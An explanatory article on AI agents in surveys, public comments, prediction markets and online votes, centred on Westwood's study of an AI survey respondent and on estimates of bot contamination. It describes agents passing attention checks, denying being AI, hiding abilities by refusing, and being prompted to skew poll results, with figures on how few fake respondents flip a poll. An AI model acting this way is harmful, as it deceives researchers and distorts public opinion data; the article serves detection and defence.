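# AI agents in surveys, public comments, prediction markets and online votes

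## How institutions read surveys, comments, prices and votes as opinion

Institutions commonly use surveys, public comment periods, prediction markets and online votes to find out what many people think. News outlets report polls, regulators read comments on draft rules, economists follow the prices of contracts on future events, and websites rank or label things by their users' votes. AI agents can now take part in all four. An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT) connected to software that lets it act, for example by filling in forms, posting comments or placing trades. Some agents act on a real person's instructions, and others act under the name of someone who does not exist. How much this harms the result depends on what the institution counts and what it assumes about who is behind each entry.

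### What each instrument counts

A survey uses the answers of a few people to estimate the opinions of many. Axios' *Thursday's health stories* (2026) reported a finding that obesity remains the country's top health threat, ahead of mental health, opioids and cancer, from an Ipsos poll of 1,225 US adults. Generalizing from these respondents to the whole country is sound only if each set of answers comes from a different member of the public, if how people got into the sample has little to do with their opinions, and if they answered for themselves.

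US agencies must usually announce a proposed rule or rule change and accept comments from the public, as Justia's *Notice and Comment* explains. Federal agencies publish the announcement in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, follows this process. Agencies are supposed to judge comments by their arguments and evidence, so one letter with new evidence about costs can outweigh a thousand copies of a form letter. But officials and campaigners also count the letters and cite the total as a measure of support, which assumes that the people named on them exist and agreed to the text. Long before language models, people exploited this assumption through astroturfing, which is organised and usually paid activity made to look like spontaneous public opinion.

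On the prediction market Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 25 cents implies a probability of 25%, because anyone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 15 cents per contract and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. *Federal Reserve Says Prediction Markets Are a Valuable Tool for Policymakers* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the implied probability of an interest-rate cut in July 2025 rose to 25% after remarks by Federal Reserve governors. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi prices with more traditional surveys and market forecasts and concludes that the prices are valuable to policymakers. Diercks works at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper carries a notice that its conclusions are the authors' own. It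 is therefore evidence that central-bank economists study these prices as expectations, but not that the Board uses them to set interest rates.

Unlike a poll, a market price reflects what traders expect, which may be the opposite of what they want. A trader with $100,000 can also move the price further than a hundred traders with $10 each. People who read the price as a forecast assume that traders have some information and stand to lose money if they are wrong. Traders don't have to be human to meet those conditions, and a program that trades on good information makes the price more accurate.

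Online votes count ballots, usually one per account. The social network X, for instance, lets volunteers write corrections to other people's posts, and shows a correction to everyone once enough volunteers with differing views have rated it helpful. Such a tally counts people only if each account belongs to a different person. The same is true of more elaborate schemes such as quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for an option costs more than the last.

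### Opt-in panels and probability samples

Pollsters have more control than other institutions over who takes part, but how much they use it varies widely. Some use opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for pay. Others use probability samples, which they draw at random from a list covering the population, so people cannot volunteer. The Axios poll used a probability sample. So does the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which picks addresses at random from a list of all US homes and writes to them by post.

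The type of panel matters for fraud because it determines how much a cheat can earn. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026 on AI and bogus respondents describes a hypothetical person who runs five bot accounts on opt-in panels. If each bot completed 200 surveys a day at $1 each, the person would earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel has only one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 each, so a cheat there would earn about $22 a month.

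Pew is arguing for its own method here, but it concedes that opt-in polls can come close to probability polls on what adults as a whole think of, say, the president. It also concedes that some probability polls in recent elections were far off because they were poorly weighted. Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. A random draw of addresses keeps out invented people, but a real panel member can still hand the questionnaire to a chatbot.

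### Assisted, delegated and fabricated responses

*Who Answered This Survey?*, an essay on AI in opinion research, describes two scenes. In the first, a bot farm records how one woman moves her mouse through a survey, varies the recording slightly, and replays it across hundreds of accounts run by AI agents. In the second, a store manager in Miami opens a survey that pays $2.50 and clicks through the first questions. When he reaches one that asks for a written answer, he tells the AI agent in his browser to finish the survey. The essay points out that a data engineer might well flag the manager and miss the bot farm.

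The bot farm's accounts are fabricated respondents, meaning participants with no real person behind them or with a real person's name used without consent. The manager's response was delegated, at least from the point where he stopped reading, meaning that an agent completed it alone because a real person told it to. If he had asked a chatbot for help with the one written question and answered the rest himself, he would have given an assisted response, in which a person uses AI to write or choose part of the response. Such limited help seems to be typical. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories with their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants. They found a single exchange with the chatbot in 40% of the assisted submissions. About half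 of the assisted submissions involved help with ratings, multiple-choice items or other fixed-form answers.

Researchers have drawn these lines in slightly different places. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) sort cases by how much the software has to manage without a person. Their paper, *Reply to Westwood*, responds to the political scientist Sean Westwood, who had built and tested an AI survey respondent. In LLM-assisted responding, a human uses a large language model (LLM) for help with answers. In simple agentic survey completion, a human gives an agent a link and the agent fills in the survey. In ecosystem-embedded autonomous completion, the agent operates inside a managed panel with no human involved, so it must also establish a credible account history and avoid the platform's checks on devices and behaviour. They object that success at filling in a survey from a link is little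 evidence that an agent could operate undetected in a panel. The distinction is sound even without their reassurances, which call for some caution because one of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) use "LLM pollution" for any involvement of language models in tasks meant to measure human responses. This involvement ranges from partial mediation to full delegation, with no clear cut-off between them. They add a third category, spillover, in which no machine is involved but people behave differently because they suspect that one is. For example, a player in a trust game may cooperate less because they think their partner is a chatbot. A bot check cannot catch spillover, because the respondent is human, and a conspicuous check may make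 it worse by leading people to suspect AI.

| Kind of response | Rothschild and colleagues | Rilla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted response | LLM-assisted responding | Partial LLM mediation |
| Delegated response | Simple agentic survey completion | Full LLM delegation |
| Fabricated respondent | Ecosystem-embedded autonomous completion | Full LLM delegation, where somebody runs many agents |
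| Human answer changed by suspicion of AI | No category | LLM spillover |

The match is rough. A fabricated respondent can also enter an open survey through an ordinary link, with no panel to fool.

### Silicon sampling

In silicon sampling, a pollster asks a language model to answer as people with certain characteristics would, and uses the output instead of interviews or alongside them. Unlike everything in the table, this doesn't deceive the pollster, though readers may still mistake the output for interviews.

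Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the method with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They turned the demographic details of real participants in large US surveys into short first-person backstories and had the model continue each one with an answer. They used real people's details to correct for a skew in the model, whose training text came disproportionately from some kinds of people. The model supplies P(V|B), the probability of a vote V given a background B, and a representative survey supplies P(B), how common each background is. Multiplying the two and adding up over all backgrounds gives an estimate for the population. The estimate depends on the model's P(V|B) being accurate, so Argyle and colleagues tested that. In one test, human judges read short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, and they thought people had written 61.7% of the human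 lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists. Argyle and colleagues made the fairly modest recommendation that researchers use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for a study with people.

Later work has tested whether simulated people resemble real ones across a whole questionnaire, which is a harder standard to meet. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared complete sets of 100 answers. For every human respondent they measured the distance to the most similar simulated one, took the 95th percentile of those distances, and divided it by the same figure for distances between humans. A score of 1 means the simulated population covers real people about as well as a second human sample would, and higher scores are worse. On the US part of the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.199 and 1.275. A crude baseline that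 drew each answer separately from the real results for that question did better, at 1.158. The baseline had an advantage because it used the real answers, which the models did not have. Stronger models or longer reasoning closed some of the gap, but no setting matched a standard statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions.

Simulated results have already reached the public as polls. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) stated that 88% of "Americans" view maternal mortality as a serious problem and that nearly 60% of "respondents" report complications in pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close. The firm Aaru produced these figures by simulating thousands of individuals, who have no experience of pregnancy or childbirth, their own or anyone else's. The document describes the simulation at the end. According to *Foolish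 Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* (Tangermann, 2026), Axios reported the results as the views of American adults and later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm.

50+1 (2026), a website that averages polls, refuses to include results from simulated respondents. It objects in principle because polling means asking people. It also has a statistical objection, that 50,000 simulated respondents contain no more information about the public than 500 do, since both are draws from the same model. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, uses "synthetic responses" rather than "synthetic sample" for a similar reason, because the method does not sample anybody.

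### How much a few false responses matter

The contamination rate, c, is the share of responses in a dataset that do not come from the people they are taken to represent. Suppose that a share p of the real respondents say yes to a question, and a share q of the false ones. The poll then shows

observed result = (1 − c)p + cq

and subtracting the true value p leaves an error of c(q − p). The error grows with the amount of contamination and with the gap between false and real answers. It does not depend on the size of the sample.

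If 4% of real respondents report a behaviour, 5% of a survey's respondents are false, and the false ones say yes half the time, the survey will show 6.3%. Real respondents contribute 0.95 × 4% = 3.8% and false ones 0.05 × 50% = 2.5%. The error of 2.3 points inflates the estimate by more than half, and about two in five of the yes answers come from false respondents. If the true rate were 50%, the same contamination would cause no error. Rare behaviours are therefore overstated most, and more so if false respondents lean towards yes. Pew reports that they do, and that opt-in polls have produced erroneous figures for military service, belief in conspiracy theories and support for political violence. A survey of churchgoing among young adults, which YouGov later withdrew, is a similar case.

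A larger sample makes the wrong figure look more certain without correcting it. When the true figure is 4% but the survey reports 6.3%, the usual margin of error around the reported figure is about 1.5 points with 1,000 respondents and about half a point with 10,000.

Someone who wants a particular result can choose how false respondents answer. If they all say yes, a proposal with 48% real support passes 50% once about 4% of respondents are false. A deliberate campaign can therefore easily change the outcome of a close contest, while random clicking would hardly affect it.

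In principle, a pollster who knew c and q could solve for p, but usually nobody knows either. One exception, where c is known, is a hybrid poll by the Public Sentiment Institute. According to *AI polls are fake polls*, an essay on Nate Silver's website, the institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, which makes c about 23%. In a wholly simulated poll, c is 100% and the formula reduces to q, so the result is whatever the model produces.

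The formula needs one adjustment for delegated and assisted responses. Each comes from a person with a real opinion, so the error is c multiplied by the difference between what the agents answered and what those same people would have answered. The error would be zero if the agents reproduced their users' views exactly. Sehgal and colleagues cite two projections for assisted responses. In one, a treatment effect shrinks from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations at 10% assistance, which is what the formula gives if assisted answers do not react to the treatment at all. In the other, an estimate rises by 2.3 points at 4.4% assistance, which requires a gap of about 52 points between the AI answers and the human ones. Both assumptions look harsh, because many of these people consulted a chatbot only once.

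### The Sybil attack

False respondents become a serious problem when one person can supply them in bulk. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many participants in a system that counts them. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which deals with networks of computers that rely on one another without a central operator. Such a network stores copies of a file on several machines in case one fails or its owner cheats, but the copies give no protection if they are all on one machine posing as several.

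Douceur argues that two strangers can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone. The system therefore gives each participant a task that uses up a scarce resource. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it ρ times and hold ρ identities. This limit applies only if everyone does the task at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities, one after another. Surveys stay open for days and comment periods for weeks, so they fall under the second case.

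Before language models, human attention limited how many survey responses or public comments anyone could fake. A person needed several minutes to read a question, pass an attention check and write two plausible sentences, so somebody who wanted a thousand identities had to put in the hours or hire people who would. An agent does the same work for very little money, so more people can afford such an attack. It is still true, as it was in 2002, that a system that cannot tell whether two accounts are two people cannot treat a count of accounts as a count of people.

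Market prices are less exposed, because a trader who splits $1,000 among ten accounts still has only $1,000 to trade with. For the other instruments, Douceur's remedy is a trusted authority that certifies each identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says that only this approach could eliminate the attack completely, but that it is costly, because someone has to check by hand or in person that nobody receives two certificates, and cancel any that are lost or stolen. Sampling from postal addresses gives a pollster some of the same protection, because an attacker cannot easily add addresses to the list. Neither certification nor address sampling would have stopped the manager in Miami, who is one person with one account but did not answer the questions.

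## Westwood's test of an AI survey respondent

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* provides the most prominent evidence that an AI agent can pass for a human survey respondent. Westwood, who teaches government at Dartmouth College, published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025, and the journal later gave it one of its annual prizes. He argues that survey researchers can no longer treat a coherent answer as a sign of a human respondent, as they long have. He also calculated how few false respondents would have reversed the results of seven polls taken just before the 2024 US presidential election.

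### Design of the agent

One part of Westwood's agent reads the questions on a survey page and enters the answers, and the other, a language model, decides what to answer. For each survey, the software randomly draws a new persona with an age, gender, race, education level, household income, state and political party, using probabilities based on Census estimates. The model also receives its earlier answers from the same survey so that it can stay consistent with them.

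Westwood used a single prompt of about 500 words for all the main experiments. It contained an instruction to answer in character but no guidance on particular questions. He developed the prompt on two groups of questions, open-ended ones and ones meant to expose superhuman ability, and then stopped changing it. The agent's results on those two groups are therefore weaker evidence than its success on other kinds of questions, which he did not use to tune the prompt.

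Westwood used OpenAI's o4-mini. He ran each core experiment 300 times, with a new persona each time, and collected 43,800 answers to 139 questions in total. He repeated some of the tasks on nine models, including models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

To save time, Westwood had the language model generate the answers directly, without the part of the agent that operates a web page. The main results therefore show how the agent answered, but provide little evidence about whether its behaviour on the page would have revealed that it was an AI. He also documented a complete run through Qualtrics, a widely used survey program, as an example.

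Westwood only wanted each completed questionnaire to look reasonable to a researcher who read it. Unlike silicon sampling, the method isn't meant to reproduce a population's opinions.

### Attention checks and denial of being an AI

Researchers use attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer, to catch people who click without reading. Westwood took 20 from four published papers, one of them about detecting AI responses. Most tested whether the respondent could follow an instruction or understand a short text. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and answered 18 of the 20 questions correctly every time.

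The 6,000 trials repeat the same 20 questions 300 times each, so they show only that the agent passes those questions reliably. Some press coverage inflated the figure. Ulea wrote in the Euronews article *AI poses 'existential threat' to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* that the tool had fooled 99.8% of "systems" in over 43,000 tests.

For another question, respondents had to type 17 if they were human or the first five digits of pi if they were a language model. The agent typed 17 every time, and seven of nine models in the wider comparison also gave the human answer. Asking respondents whether they are AIs is therefore a weak safeguard. The agent also never claimed to have done something impossible or extremely unlikely, such as visiting the moon or being elected president, although careless human respondents sometimes make such claims.

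It also had to read and reason about short scenarios. In one, a disease threatens 600 people. Under Program A, 400 will die, while Program B offers a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everyone does. When asked which program had the more certain effect, the agent chose A and explained that B was a gamble.

### Consistent personas and remaining tells

The agent's answers were consistent with its personas and with one another. Average monthly rent rose from $591 in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 in the highest, and personas who paid more rent reported more bathrooms. Personas aged 35 to 44 had about two children and spent about four hours a week at their children's sporting events. Those over 65 had about three children but spent no time at their sporting events, because the model treated the children as adults. One 88-year-old persona explained that her children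 were grown. In written answers, less educated personas used shorter words and made more spelling mistakes.

The agent can be too consistent. None of the personas under 30 owned a home, though some real Americans that age do. On a scale that measures how much people enjoy thinking, the agent's answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.99. This statistic measures how closely answers to related questions go together, and its maximum is 1. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, found that the models generally produce higher alphas than people do. On another scale, which measures the desire to see society thrown into chaos, the agent never agreed with two of the items. Westwood thinks the model's safety training probably contributed.

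The clearest sign that the respondent was an AI was that it knew too much. The agent named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person, and 90.7% when asked for the capital of its persona's own state. Accuracy was 95.5% for personas with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% for those who had not finished high school. But a respondent who knows most of the capitals may just like geography, so this sign is more useful for judging a batch of responses than for rejecting one person.

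Westwood also set tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as writing a program in FORTRAN, an old programming language, or quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of the time. Its lowest refusal rate was 88.3%, on a calculus problem. Declining hides the agent's ability, but Gordon argues in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that such uniform refusal is itself suspicious. Gordon works for Prolific and so has an interest in the answer. His objection is reasonable, but the study's data can't test it because Westwood did not give the same tasks to people.

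### Instructions to favour a side

Westwood also tested whether adding a sentence or two to the prompt could steer the answers. Without the addition, 86.3% of responses named China as America's main military rival and the rest named Russia. When he told the agent never to give answers negative toward China, 11.7% named China and 88.0% named Russia. He then translated the whole prompt into Russian, Mandarin and Korean, and the agent still gave suitable answers in English.

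A partisan instruction had an even stronger effect. The Republican share in a question about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38.3% to 97.3% when Westwood told the agent to favour Republicans, and fell to 1.0% when he told it to favour Democrats. Approval of President Trump went from 34% to 98% under the first instruction and to zero under the second. The personas' stated party affiliations hardly changed.

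A poll made up entirely of such respondents would look absurd, but Westwood is concerned that somebody could add a few to a genuine sample. The instructions push q in the error formula, c(q − p), almost to 0% or 100%, so a few would be enough to change who leads a poll of a close race.

### The seven polls before the 2024 election

Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents, and no agent took part in any of them. He calculated that adding 10 to 52 respondents who all favoured the trailing candidate would have changed who was ahead.

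In a poll of 1,600 people, a candidate with a one-point lead is ahead by 16 people. Adding 16 respondents who all choose the opponent produces a tie, and a seventeenth reverses the result. Those 17 would make up about 1% of the enlarged sample. If n people take part and the lead is a fraction L of them, an attacker needs more than L × n added respondents to reverse the result.

The number is small mainly because the race was close. Reversing a ten-point lead in a poll of the same size would take 161 false respondents. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is also well within the margin of error, so a careful reader would have considered the race too close to call both before and after the attack. Polling averages had Kamala Harris slightly ahead, but Trump won the popular vote by about a point and a half, so the ordinary polling error was larger than one point.

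Westwood therefore also calculated that it would take between 55 and 97 false respondents to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. In the example with 1,600 people, the margin on one candidate's share is about 2.4 points, and about 56 added respondents would give the new leader a lead larger than that. His range is in line with this method. But the margin on the lead is about twice as large, because support that one candidate gains usually comes from the other. Exceeding this larger margin in the example would take nearly 100 false respondents, which would still be only 6% of the sample.

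Polling averages offer some protection. Westwood simulated an attacker who gets into five of ten polls and adds fewer than 30 respondents to each sample of 1,500. That moves each of the five by about two points and the average of all ten by about one, enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie. Since no single poll stands out, an analyst looking for outliers would probably miss the attack. Many issues have no polling average because only one or two pollsters have asked about them.

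### What the threshold assumes

The count of 17 assumes that the attacker can get 17 respondents into the sample. Westwood says this is easiest when a pollster accepts anyone who clicks an online invitation, and probably impossible when the pollster draws telephone numbers or addresses at random. Face-to-face interviews nearly eliminate the problem, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*.

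Opt-in panels fall in between, because the pollster usually invites only some of the members. Suppose a panel has 100,000 members and the pollster picks whom to invite at random. If agents and people are equally likely to respond, the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts to make up 1% of a typical sample. If people answer one invitation in ten and agents answer all of them, about 100 accounts are enough. Westwood tested whether an agent could answer questionnaires, but not whether an attacker could create 100 accounts that pass a panel's identity checks.

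Many pollsters also set quotas, such as a fixed number of women over 65, and turn away anyone who arrives after a quota is full. A false respondent then takes a real person's place instead of adding to the total. This hardly changes the threshold. If 16 false respondents replace 16 typical real ones, the leader is ahead by just under 16 among the remaining 1,584 people, and the false respondents cancel that lead. However, quotas limit which personas can get in at a given moment.

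Weighting can change the number much more, because the simple calculation counts everyone equally. Nine false respondents with an average weight of 2 can overcome a lead of 16, but it takes 33 if their average weight is 0.5. Weighting by party would help against an attacker whose respondents all claimed to be Republicans, because the pollster would count each Republican less. But it would do little against Westwood's agent, whose personas kept a normal mix of parties and changed only their opinions.

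### Answers that confirm the researcher's hypothesis

AI agents can distort a survey experiment even if nobody intends to manipulate it. In these experiments, researchers show different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers. Participants who guess what the researchers hope to find may give answers that support it, which is called a demand effect.

Westwood repeated a well-known experiment about whether people are less willing to attack a democracy than another kind of state. He then asked the agent what the study was about. It identified the hypothesis in 84.7% of trials when the target was a democracy and in 96.3% when it was not. Its answers also fitted the hypothesis much better than people's answers did:

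| Support for a US strike on | Westwood's agent | People in an earlier replication |
|---|---|---|
| A non-democracy | 57% | 50% |
| A democracy | 23% | 41% |
| Difference | 34 points | 9 points |

The human results in the table come from *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018), which repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants. Telling some participants what the researchers expected to find did not change the results, and even paying participants to answer that way had no consistent effect. Human respondents seem to produce few demand effects, so agents that answer surveys could introduce a bias that online experiments had largely avoided.

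Westwood showed that the agent could name the hypothesis and that it exaggerated the effect, but not that it exaggerated because it had worked out the hypothesis. Language models may exaggerate for other reasons. *Plausible but Not Valid* traces inflated effect sizes to answers that are too coherent and vary too little. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the agent different things about the purpose of the study, as Mummolo and Peterson did with people.

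The size of the exaggeration also depends on the experiment. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, Westwood found an increase of only 3 points. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compared several models with people in an experiment on how accurate statements seem. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but their sizes varied by model.

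The direction of the error matters more to a researcher than its cause. If 5% of participants are agents like Westwood's and the true difference is 9 points, the study will show 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 34, or about 10.3 points. If the same 5% click at random, the difference shrinks to about 8.6. Random clicking makes a real effect harder to find, while agents make it look larger. A researcher who gets the expected result has less reason to check the data.

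### Cost compared with paid humans

Westwood estimates that completing a typical survey costs about five cents in model fees. If the survey pays $1.50, whoever runs the agent keeps about $1.45, while a human needs several minutes to earn the same amount. At five cents each, the 52 respondents needed for the most resistant of the seven polls would cost $2.60.

That price leaves out the cost of accounts and the earnings lost when a platform catches one. Gordon points out that well-run platforms allow one account per person, limit how many surveys each can take, and ban cheats permanently. Evading good detection can also cost far more than five cents. In later tests reported in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), the only agent that was never caught cost $6.23 per survey, while a participant would have earned $1.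 The agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people.

At $6.23 per response, nobody would run such an agent for the money. Someone who wanted to change a poll might still pay that, since 17 responses would cost about $106. Getting the accounts and preparing for the questionnaire would be harder than paying. The designer of the undetected agent knew the tests in advance and could practise on them, which someone else might not be able to do.

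### Limits of the study

Rothschild and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether an agent can survive in a live panel. Dartmouth's announcement, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, nevertheless states that Westwood tested every AI detection method in use and that all of them failed. His paper supports the narrower conclusion that the questions researchers commonly put in surveys to catch bots and careless people did not catch this agent.

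Rothschild and colleagues also object that nobody can validate the central claims because Westwood withheld his code. This is partly right, because he published the code that generates and analyses the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them to Qualtrics, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore verify the attention-check results but cannot run the complete agent against a platform's defences.

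Westwood acknowledges that he also had no human comparison group for most of the tasks. He argues that he didn't need one because the agent only had to pass existing checks. That is a fair argument for measuring the pass rate, but it doesn't show that the responses are indistinguishable from human ones. Real respondents sometimes fail attention checks, so a batch of responses that almost never fails might stand out.

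Westwood did not measure how many respondents in real surveys are AI agents. Researchers still dispute that number, and he says he does not believe agents dominate online panels.

The models Westwood tested are now old. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove two of them, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, from ChatGPT in February 2026, though software developers kept access at that point. Newer models have little room to improve on a 99.8% pass rate, but their knowledge of state capitals, their refusals and their answers to psychological scales may differ, so a pollster should not rely on the particular signs that Westwood found.

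He expects trick questions to soon stop working for the same reason, and warns that harder ones would exclude real people with less education or weaker English. He would rather have panel companies disclose how often they verify their members' identities, how many surveys each member may take, and whether members answer from where they claim to live. He also suggests returning to address-based sampling for research that needs very reliable data. Surveys could also check identity at the start, but Westwood notes that this cannot guarantee that the person who passed the check is the one who answers.

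## Measuring how many online respondents are machines

Several teams tried in 2026 to measure how many survey respondents are AI agents, and their headline figures range from under 1% to 41%. None could directly observe who or what was answering, so each figure is the share of respondents who failed some test for machines. That can differ a good deal from the actual share of machines.

### The two largest comparisons

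Zhang and colleagues, whose tests one expensive agent evaded, put the same survey on seven online platforms. They built 12 tests for AI into it and tried them on 211 people in person and on several AI agents. Five tests worked well, meaning that fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of the commercial agents failed each one. The best of them flagged unusually fast or even typing, too few keystrokes, or unnatural pasting. The researchers then counted anyone who failed at least one of the five tests as a possible AI. That rule flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, every commercial agent that worked alone, and between 6% and 41% of the online respondents, depending on the platform.

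A team including Andrew Gordon of Prolific and David Rothschild got much lower figures from a larger sample in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from 10 platforms. Their main test looked for signs that software was operating the browser. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an old marketplace for small online tasks, and at most 1% on any other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a news report on the study's first version, gives the totals as under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers and about 16% of 400 from MTurk.

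| | Zhang and colleagues | Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 893 respondents, seven platforms | 5,200 respondents, 10 platforms |
| Main test | Failing any of five tests, including typing and hidden instructions | Signs of an automated browser |
| People used to check for false alarms | 211, tested in person | 124, recruited online through Prolific |
| Flagged on MTurk | 41% | 11% to 16% |
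| Flagged elsewhere | 6% to 20% | 1% or less |
| Who was behind it | Researchers at five universities | Prolific paid; two authors work there and a third used to advise it |

Westwood and Samuel Frederick called AI contamination "real and substantial" in the title of a 2026 reply in PNAS. They had audited one platform, identifying AI by typing speed and pasting. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, which also circulated as *Mission Possible*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. They found high-quality data on some platforms but not others. They recommend recruiting broadly for a first study, then inviting back only the people who gave good data for the main study.

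### From flag rate to contamination rate

A test for machines makes two kinds of error. It misses some machines, so its detection rate may be below 100%, and it wrongly flags some people, which is its false-positive rate. If c is the contamination rate, then

flag rate = c × detection rate + (1 − c) × false-positive rate

and solving for c gives

c = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

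For Prolific, Zhang and colleagues' figures give (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or 3.7%, if the tests catch every machine. The same calculation for all seven platforms gives a range of about 4% to 40%:

| Platform | Respondents | Failed at least one test | Estimated share of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% |
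| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The samples are too small to justify reporting the estimates to a decimal place. The Prolific estimate compares 12 people out of 200 with 5 out of 211, and sampling error makes anything from zero to about 8% plausible. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Prolific and the people they tested in person. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) nevertheless wrote in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary published alongside the study, that it confirmed significant penetration by AI bots on all major platforms, which is true of at most the six platforms other than Prolific.

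The estimates rise if the tests miss some machines. When a person helped ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser, through the survey, the five tests caught it only two-thirds of the time, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. If every machine on the platforms were that hard to catch, the estimates would be 5.6% for Prolific and 60% for MTurk. An agent that no test can catch would not show up in the flag rate. Zhang and colleagues think the cost makes large-scale use of such agents unlikely.

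### People who fail tests for machines

The false-positive rate of 2.4% comes from people who took the survey while a research assistant ran the session. People at home can look up answers or paste in text, and may then fail a test meant to detect machines. A person clicking at random can also pick the answer that AI agents would choose by following hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that noncompliant people may account for some of the failures. They also used the same 211 people to choose the five tests and to calculate the false-positive rate, so the rate is probably slightly too low.

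If 6% of real people on Prolific failed at least one test, the estimated share of machines there would fall to zero. On MTurk, the estimate would still be 34% even if 10% of real people failed at least one. Inattentive people could therefore explain most of the failures on the better platforms, but would have to be very common to explain the failures on MTurk.

Low-quality human answers were a large problem before AI agents were widely available. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a November 2024 Pew survey of 11,114 people that included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 18% failed at least one trap question. A commercial screening service would have rejected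 nearly half the sample. But when researchers read the answers to an open-ended question, they classified only 1% as probably written by AI.

Mercer notes that these AI answers had a distinctive style and that subtler ones may have gone undetected. Even so, most of the 18% were probably not language models, because saying yes to everything is more typical of a careless person or a simple script than of an agent like Westwood's.

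Gordon and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion about the responses they flagged on MTurk. According to Retraction Watch, these were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the team gave the survey to three AI chatbots, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged responses therefore probably came from scripted bots, older programs that fill in forms without understanding them. The responses still count toward the contamination rate, because no person gave them, but they are poor evidence that AI agents are answering surveys.

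Respondents who fail tests can also change a study's results, whether or not they are machines. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed the tests and 1.04 among those who passed. Removing those who failed lowered the MTurk average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person result. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that AI responses can shift results, but people who had used AI to answer would probably also rate the practice as acceptable.

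Unusual data can also lead researchers to suspect machines without good reason. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) reported that they suspected several of the 39 Prolific participants in a reaction-time experiment were bots. People's reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses and depend partly on the previous response. Some participants' times lacked one or more of these features and looked more like simulated data. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov objected that unusual reaction times do not imply bots. The original team conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their markers could not establish the presence of bots, but they still considered such studies vulnerable. Westwood and Frederick's audit was a reply to the first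 of these letters.

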